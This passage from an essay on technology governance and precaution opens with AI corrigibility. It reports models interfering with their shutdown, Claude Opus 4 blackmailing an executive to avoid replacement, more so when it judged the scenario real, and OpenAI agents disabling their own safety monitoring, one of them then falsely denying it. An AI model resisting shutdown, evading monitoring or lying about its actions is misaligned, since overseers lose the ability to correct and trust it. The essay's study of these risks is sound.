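Here the robot would get 50 points. It would expect 100 whether or not anyone pressed the button, so it would lose two points by interfering and gain nothing. But if the button broke by accident and repairing it took as long as moving one box, the robot would score 100 by leaving it broken and 99 by repairing it, so it fails the third requirement. Soares and his co-authors did not find a complete solution. The software layer in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* is part of the same line of research.

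*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that is unsure what people want and treats being switched off as information about their wishes. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance that it does 10 points of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, while letting the owner decide is worth 6, because the owner will stop the action if it is harmful.

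This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 points. If the owner makes the wrong decision 2% of the time, waiting for permission is worth only about 9.7. So a confident robot with a fallible owner has a reason to ignore the owner, and it may be most confident when it is badly mistaken about what the owner wants.

These calculations cannot predict how today's language models will behave, because the models do not simply maximise one fixed score. Researchers have to find that out by experiment. The calculations still show why a harmless task is not enough reason to assume that a system will accept shutdown.

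### Shutdown experiments

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, ran the best-known experiments and described them in *Shutdown resistance in large language models*. They had a model solve a series of easy maths problems on a test computer. Partway through, the model was told that the computer would shut down if it requested the next problem. The researchers counted how often the model interfered with the shutdown to finish the series.

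In an early round of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its shutdown 79 times when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown, and 7 times when the instructions did. The full study covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Most of the models' behaviour depended heavily on how the instructions were worded, but even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the rate of interference reached 97% in the worst case.

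Some people took these results as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation. The models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had said which mattered more. When the researchers told them plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering. Another possible explanation is that training had rewarded models for getting round obstacles in maths and programming tasks, and that they treated the shutdown as another obstacle.

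The ambiguity explanation fits those models well, but it fits the worst cases in the larger study less well because the instructions there were explicit. When somebody is trying to stop a machine, the cause matters less than whether it stops, but the cause matters a lot for fixing the behaviour, since clearer instructions take much less work than new training.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher situation in *Agentic Misalignment*. They placed sixteen models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model that handled email learned that an executive planned to replace it, and also learned a damaging secret about the executive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. This is weak evidence of how often models would do so in real use, because the scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and the researchers knew of no such case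 outside of tests.

In a version of the blackmail experiment where Claude Opus 4 had to say whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said yes and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The model may have behaved differently in stories it found less believable. But if a model is more obedient when it recognises a test, good results will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk report. All the models in these two studies are now old, and the rates do not carry over to current ones.

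### OpenAI's monitoring incidents and Microsoft's draft code

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, which it called "benign", but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

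Nobody set up these situations as a test, so they can't be dismissed as contrived. But two cases cannot show how common the behaviour is, especially since OpenAI has not said how many similar tasks went normally. Even if the agents were not trying to avoid oversight, they made mistakes harder to find. In Collingridge's terms, that lengthens the response time, and a false denial lengthens it further.

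Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models a month earlier. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

This ranking resembles the clear instruction that stopped the interference in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, and it addresses the excess persistence that OpenAI suspected. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training. It plans to revise the code and use it to guide development from 2027, and no one will be able to test whether its models follow it until then. A model that gives up more often will seem less useful to some customers, so the company will have to accept some commercial cost if it follows the code.

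### When people do not use the off switch

Even if an AI system obeyed perfectly, people would still have to decide whether to shut it down. Rost argues that making shutdown technically possible is not enough, and that identifiable human institutions must have the authority to order it and be able to use that authority with the abilities they have.

Users can resist a correction even when the machine accepts it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, with a newer one. The old model did nothing to prolong its own use, but many users had grown attached to it or had built their work around it, and they complained so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

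An AI model is harder to control or withdraw once copies have been released. In February 2023 Meta shared a language model called LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online. Meta asked websites to remove it, but other copies remained. A copy may stop when the person running it gives the order, but that person doesn't answer to Meta, and a regulator may not know the copy exists. On the other hand, a public service that can run a released model on its own computers depends less on one supplier and has an alternative if it wants to stop using another model.

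Operators may also have good commercial reasons not to intervene. Suppose stopping an AI system for a day to check it would cost its operator £2 million. Engineers think there is a 10% chance of a fault that would do £50 million of damage, so the expected damage is £5 million and the check is worth its cost. But if customers and bystanders would suffer 80% of the damage, the operator's own expected loss is only £1 million, so it saves money by letting the system run. The more customers depend on the system, the more a day's interruption costs. Making the operator pay for a large enough share of the damage would change its decision, even if the system stayed the same.

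Competition adds to the problem, because a company that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is one reason people disagree about whether companies or governments should slow AI development. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, though such an order would do little about copies people have already downloaded. The office can also demand documents and test a model without the company's consent, which METR cannot do.

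## Decision models and hard cases: when precaution cannot be replaced

Collingridge's advice assumes that people will still be able to correct a mistake when they discover it. If they won't be able to, as with an AI model once others have copied it, they have to restrict or delay the technology before they know whether it does harm. Since 1974, economists have been working out when such precaution is worth its drawbacks.

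### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is too favourable to irreversible projects. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but they can't bring back the forests once it is built. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

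A small example shows why. Suppose a new pesticide would bring farmers benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and scientists will know by the end of the first period whether or not anyone uses it. If it is harmful, using it even once pollutes the groundwater permanently, a loss of 100. Farmers who have already started will then carry on, because the water is spoiled anyway. On average, the two choices are worth:

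use at once: 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0

wait: 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is better because farmers then use the pesticide only if it is safe.

Now suppose that the soil can absorb one period's use, so that only use in the second period does harm. Farmers can start at once and stop if the news is bad:

use at once: 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18

Waiting is still worth 8, which is now 10 less than using the pesticide at once. The benefits, the chance of harm and the size of the loss haven't changed. Immediate use is worth more only because people can still prevent the loss after they learn about it.

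Economists call the advantage that comes from learning "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the groundwater example, farmers who waited but learned nothing would never use the pesticide, because using it in the second period would be worth 10 − 20 = −10. Waiting would then be worth 0 instead of 8, so the quasi-option value is 8.

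Irreversible steps can still be right. If the chance of harm is only 5%, using the pesticide at once is worth 15 and waiting is worth 9.5. Waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above about 11%. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would approve the pesticide at any chance below 20%, and so would make the mistake Henry described when the chance is between 11% and 20%. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) criticize another economist for confusing the quasi-option value, which is never negative in examples like this one, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative.

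### When only use reveals the harm

Scientists in the example learn the truth whatever the farmers do. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and they call it dependent learning when the information comes only from going ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field off California is worth developing. But a biologist can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that most doubts about environmental damage could be resolved by independent learning. Doubts about technology often require dependent learning. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone could have learned what cars would do to suburbs before many people were driving.

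If only use reveals whether the pesticide pollutes groundwater, waiting teaches nothing. It is worth 0, the same as using the pesticide everywhere at once, and a small trial is better than either. Suppose farmers try the pesticide on a tenth of their land, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible loss, and the trial shows whether it is safe:

contained trial: 1 − 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 7

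This works only if the damage stays on the trial land. If polluted water could spread everywhere, the trial would risk the whole loss of 100. Even if farmers went on to use the pesticide everywhere in the second period, the trial would be worth:

uncontained trial: 1 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −9

Gene drives are an extreme case of this difficulty. They are genetic changes that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so a few released mosquitoes could in principle alter a whole wild population. *Technology Governance* describes recommendations that researchers test a gene drive in phases, from the first research plan to monitoring after release, and decide beforehand what evidence would justify moving to each new phase. But the recommendations don't include performance goals, such as how stable a drive must remain as the organism evolves, so a team could follow them all and still not know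 how safe its drive must be.

### Precaution can be irreversible too

In the pesticide example, waiting gives up only the first period's benefits. Other precautions require equipment that nobody can resell. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the resulting conflict for a pollutant that builds up over time. People who expect to learn more may want to pollute less now, to avoid permanent damage, but they may also want to spend less on pollution control, in case it turns out to be unnecessary.

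Suppose that filters for a country's power stations cost £12 billion. There is a 20% chance that the smoke is seriously harmful, and scientists will know in five years. If it is harmful, five more years of smoke will do £30 billion of permanent damage. Fitting the filters now costs £12 billion for certain, while waiting costs on average:

0.2 × (12 + 30) = £8.4 billion

Waiting is cheaper, although the damage is irreversible. Fitting the filters now would be cheaper if the five years of smoke could do more than £48 billion of damage, or if the owners could resell unneeded filters for £8 billion, which would reduce the average cost to 12 − 0.8 × 8 = £5.6 billion. So Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct applies to precautions as well. A ban that a government can lift is easier to justify than a permanent investment that gives the same protection.

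Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculated how much difference a sunk cost can make. In one of his models, a government can cut emissions to zero once and for all, and it can never recover the cost. Meanwhile, estimates of the harm keep drifting up and down. The government should act only when the estimated harm exceeds the level that would ordinarily justify the cost by a factor of:

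γ / (γ − 1), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here *r* is the discount rate and σ is how much the estimate typically changes in a year, assuming it has no upward or downward trend. If *r* is 4% and σ is 20%, γ and the factor are both 2. The government should therefore wait until the harm looks twice as bad as an ordinary analysis would require. This result assumes that the government can never relax the policy.

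### Why expecting to learn can make people less careful

It seems obvious that people who expect to know more soon should keep their options open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed this for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for roads. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave now.

But Epstein found no such rule for someone deciding how much to save. Money spent today can't be invested later, so a person who expects better information about investments has a reason to save more. The same person can also worry less about the future, which is a reason to spend more. Which effect is stronger depends on the person's attitude to risk.

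Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this to a product that may turn out to be toxic and whose damage depends on total use so far. They wanted to know whether economic theory supports the precautionary principle. Governments stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration that, under this principle, scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

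They compared two societies facing the same risk, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it. That society can adjust its later use to what scientists discover, so it has less to fear and may use more of the product now. However, it will also use a lot if the news is good, which makes its future less predictable and gives it a reason to hold back now. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, the society that expects to learn should use less now only if:

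prudence > 2 × risk aversion

Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. Under one widely used model of preferences, the condition holds only if people would accept a 50–50 gamble between doubling and halving everything they consume. Many people would surely refuse. The condition requires the model's measure of risk aversion to be below 1, and Gollier and colleagues report estimates of it from 0.1 to 100.

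In the simulation with a value of 0.5, expecting to learn more cut present use from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if nobody could remove the product once it had accumulated. With a value of 2, expecting to learn more increased present use, unless the damage was irreversible, in which case it could raise or lower it.

These results mean that expecting to know more later is not always an extra reason to restrict a toxic product now. The product may still be dangerous enough to restrict whatever people expect to learn. Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to keep more flexibility under more uncertainty has a weak economic basis. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it too finds exceptions.

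The case for waiting is strongest when people face a single yes-or-no decision, can't undo a yes, and will learn the truth without acting. Even then, people who compete with each other may not wait. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, or when pollution is global. For example, a farmer who waits loses the benefit of the pesticide, and the neighbours may still pollute the groundwater they share.

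### When later correction fails

Using the pesticide at once was worth 18 if people could prevent the loss after learning about it, and 0 if they couldn't. Usually they can't be sure which it will be. Let *q* be the chance that people cannot stop using a harmful technology in time, and *H* the loss if they don't. Using it at once is then worth:

18 − 0.2 × q × (H − 10)

Waiting is worth 8. With a loss of 100, using the technology at once is better than waiting if *q* is below 56%, so even unreliable correction is good enough. The threshold falls to 5% with a loss of 1,000 and to 0.5% with a loss of 10,000. The worse the possible harm, the more certain people have to be that they can correct it. Four conditions make this certainty hard to get.

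The harm may be irreversible or may spread on its own. Closing a factory stops its pollution, but an organism that has escaped from a laboratory can keep reproducing after the laboratory closes.

People may also respond too slowly to a technology that spreads quickly, like the scooters that doubled in number every year. If use doubles at a steady rate, they can respond in time only if:

time to notice + time to act < doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable use / present use)

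Suppose 1,000 people use a product now, and a country could tolerate at most a million users if it proved harmful. The number of users can double about ten times before reaching that limit, which takes ten years if it doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month. Diseases caused by asbestos usually appear decades after exposure, so neither period would be long enough to reveal the harm from a product like that.

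A first failure may be intolerable, even if very unlikely. Trial and error works for cars because a country can survive many crashes while engineers learn from them, but nobody could learn this way from an accident that destroyed the country.

Finally, people may lose the means of correction. The American government lost its alternative to the space shuttle by phasing out conventional rockets. An AI system that lacks machine corrigibility could remove the means of correction more directly, by preventing its own shutdown or disabling the monitoring that would reveal a fault.

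### Recombinant DNA and dangerous viruses

Biologists and governments have restricted some research before anyone had established that it was harmful, and they have done the same with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases meet the four conditions to different degrees:

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the harm? | Not if engineered bacteria spread | Not if a new virus spreads | Only over many decades |
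| Could it spread before they respond? | Possibly | Yes, within weeks | Yes, because the gases last so long |
| Could they tolerate a first failure? | Nobody knew in 1974 | Perhaps not | Yes, because the damage grows slowly |
| Could they still correct it? | They could stop the research but not the bacteria | They could stop the research but not the virus | They could stop production and use substitutes |

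Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with it, partly because bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. The following year, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for more worrying experiments. Some rules required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

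The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Researchers then tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. This experiment was the kind of contained trial that is worth running in the pesticide example. As such evidence accumulated, the NIH relaxed the restrictions in stages. They were easy to lift because they consisted mostly of rules.

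*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives two readings of this history. The experts may have assessed the danger responsibly and shown that it was small, or they may have known so little that their assessment was a kind of ceremony and they were lucky. The later tests support the first reading, but scientists ran them after much of the research had resumed.

Gain-of-function research is harder to judge. Scientists alter a virus to find out, for example, whether it could spread more easily. In 2011 two teams produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. The American government paused funding for some experiments in October 2014, after accidents in its own laboratories, and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered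 another suspension, at least until officials had written a new policy.

A pause can't show whether a particular mutation would make a virus spread, because somebody has to do the experiment to find out. But people can study laboratory accidents without making new viruses. If each laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance every year of infecting a worker, fifty laboratories working for ten years would have a 63% chance of at least one infection. Most infected workers would probably not infect anyone else. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory and infected nine people before health officials stopped it. But if a virus spreads as easily as ordinary flu, even a small chance of failing to stop an outbreak may be too high.

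Governments pay for much of this research, which helps them control it. Parson sees a further advantage in the scientists being a small, well-connected group. Neither advantage would help much with an experiment that an amateur could do cheaply at home.

Particle colliders raised an even more extreme worry, that smashing heavy nuclei together in new machines near New York and Geneva might start a process that would destroy the Earth. Some experts thought this possible, and others thought it impossible. Nobody could run a trial small enough to be safe. Scientists had time to assess the danger without a moratorium because the machines were still under construction. They decided to go ahead, and no disaster followed. But we can learn little about the quality of their reasoning from that outcome, because nobody would be here to discuss it if they had been wrong.

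### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978. This first step was fairly cheap because manufacturers had other ways to make a can spray.

Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, though the evidence became much stronger within months.

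The agreement also required expert panels to review the science, the damage and the available substitutes in 1990 and at least every four years after that. A large majority of members could tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the deadline for rich countries was brought forward from 2000 to 1996. This is planned adaptation that began with a restriction rather than a promise to study the problem.

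Starting early mattered because the gases last so long. One common CFC stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average, so about 60% of it remains fifty years after emissions stop. Scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until around 2066. Every year of delay would have added gas that nobody had a practical way to remove.

The precaution caused a new problem because many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to cut HFCs too. Monitoring also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The members could correct both problems because they had kept consulting scientists, taking measurements and meeting regularly after the first agreement.

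The ozone agreement was easier to reach than many others would be, because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs and could profit from selling the substitutes. Governments that try to restrict a technology with thousands of producers and no good replacement shouldn't expect such quick cooperation.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies were becoming too cautious. A few days after the Three Mile Island accident, in *Trial Without Error* (1979), he attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. The early steam engine would never have passed that test. People make machines safer by building them, finding what goes wrong and improving the next version, so a society that allows fewer trials also keeps more of its existing dangers.

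Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from trouble. People can imagine endless dangers, and what they spend on preventing them isn't available for the danger that arrives. Only large organisations can afford to rule out every conceivable harm, so strict rules drive out small competitors. The survivors then tend to respond to a surprise in the same way, which may be the wrong way. Precaution can also be unfair, because poor people suffer most when it makes energy more expensive.

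He recommended a variety of energy sources. Solar power might be vulnerable to a change in climate and nuclear power to an accident, so a country should have both. He even said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. This is close to Collingridge's advice, though Collingridge was much more hostile to nuclear power.

*Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, a free-market research organisation, makes a related objection to precaution. A country that avoids nuclear power because of a possible catastrophe will probably burn more fossil fuel, which is also seriously dangerous, so a rule that forbids every risky choice would forbid both nuclear power and fossil fuel.

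In his letter, Wildavsky wanted people to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the others as they came. In *Searching for Safety*, he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy. His argument is strongest for frequent, limited failures that leave people able to respond. It is not much help in deciding which dangers are bad enough to be exceptions, which is usually what people disagree about.

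Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, began by asking why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite some close calls. They studied five dangers, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks* lists as toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research, damage to the ozone layer, and the greenhouse effect.

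Morone and Woodhouse gave part of the credit to deliberate strategy, which they saw as a more sophisticated form of trial and error. Regulators often started with cautious limits, tested for the worst dangers instead of waiting for accidents, and changed the limits as they learned. This strategy answers Wildavsky's main complaint, because such precautions make trials possible. The biologists at Asilomar could have both learning and safety, since their safety rules let them get back to work.

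As with nuclear power, a few decades without a catastrophe prove little, and a study limited to the United States leaves out the chemical leak that killed thousands at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The greenhouse effect has turned out much worse than the other four. A strategy of starting cautiously is useful only if someone adopts it, and governments kept increasing emissions for decades despite plenty of warning.

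### Restrict first, adjust later

Parson wants governments to be more willing to restrict a dangerous technology before they know exactly which restrictions it needs. They would probably control too much at first, then tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learned. They might intervene early in a technology's development, limit certain uses in advance, or even restrict research likely to produce abilities that would be dangerous and hard to control.

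His example is a gene-editing kit that amateurs could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people can design microbes at home, a government has little chance of supervising them all. It can either control how such abilities develop and spread before that point, or hope for the best.

Parson also wants officials to take seriously dangers that are more speculative. He suggests asking how people might want to use a new ability, even if nobody can yet test the answer by normal scientific standards. Experts would try to describe the possible dangers and estimate bounds on their size, stating their uncertainty openly and in numbers where possible. This approach could have helped with the car, whose social effects depended on what people chose to do with it. It could also let frightening stories draw attention away from more likely problems, though Parson hopes worst cases would not dominate.

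He would give expert agencies more power to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover, because legislators can't rewrite a definition every time the technology changes. He admits that this would move some authority away from elected bodies and raise hard questions about accountability and companies' right to challenge a decision.

The weakest part of the proposal is the promise to loosen controls later. Most of the American reviews that McCray and his co-authors examined did not lead to adaptation, and a rule can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, as the extra metal in cast parts shows. The NIH did relax its rules on recombinant DNA, but thousands of scientists were pressing it to do so, and experiments gave it good reasons. When a restriction mainly hurts companies that don't exist yet, there may be nobody to ask for its removal. A government that restricts a technology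 early should therefore pay for research on whether the restriction is necessary, and say beforehand what results would lead it to lift the restriction.

### The dispute over slowing AI

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about whether the four conditions apply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to turn new methods into products and to change how people work. If so, people will have time to find and correct mistakes.

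They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal and make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. They also warn that drastic measures against a superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with harms similar to those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still thought that human and organisational change would set the pace of its effects.

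*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an essay by an engineer who writes as prof serious, adds that restrictions can prolong the uncertainty that justified them by preventing the experiments that would resolve it. The essay proposes an observatory to collect reports of harm and near misses, with a direct route to authorities who can quickly restrict a particular use. This is more demanding than waiting to see what happens, and few governments have anything like it.

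Others want to slow down before the evidence of harm is complete. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) also supported a slowdown, but acknowledged that slowing innovation would be hard practically and politically.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that companies be required to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside each company. Governments could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

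One disagreement is about which kind of speed matters. An AI company can start using its own model for research within days, though hospitals and law firms may well take years to adopt it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Amodei's proposed wait applies to that internal use, so slow adoption elsewhere is not a good argument against it, though it would be one against delaying the use of AI in hospitals.

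Resilience suits fraud and many cyberattacks because, after a first serious failure, victims can recover and others can improve their defences. It would not help if an AI system caused a catastrophe that left people unable to respond. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is, but the worse the possible loss, the less likely it has to be to justify a precaution, especially a temporary one that imposes little burden.

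A wait of 60 to 90 days has fairly minor drawbacks if every leading company observes it, and it is easy to abandon if it proves useless. The drawbacks are greater if rivals in other countries carry on. The wait could also favour established companies if the accompanying rules are expensive to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei's company would have to obey the rules, but it could afford them more easily than a new competitor.

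The wait would be useful only if somebody used it to learn. METR had ten business days to test one of Anthropic's recent models, so 60 to 90 days would give outside testers roughly four to six times as long. They might still miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a model, which a staged release would teach them more about. The tests might also be unfinished when the wait ends. Under Amodei's plan, a government could still block the next round of training, but officials would have to decide beforehand whether unfinished tests justify that.
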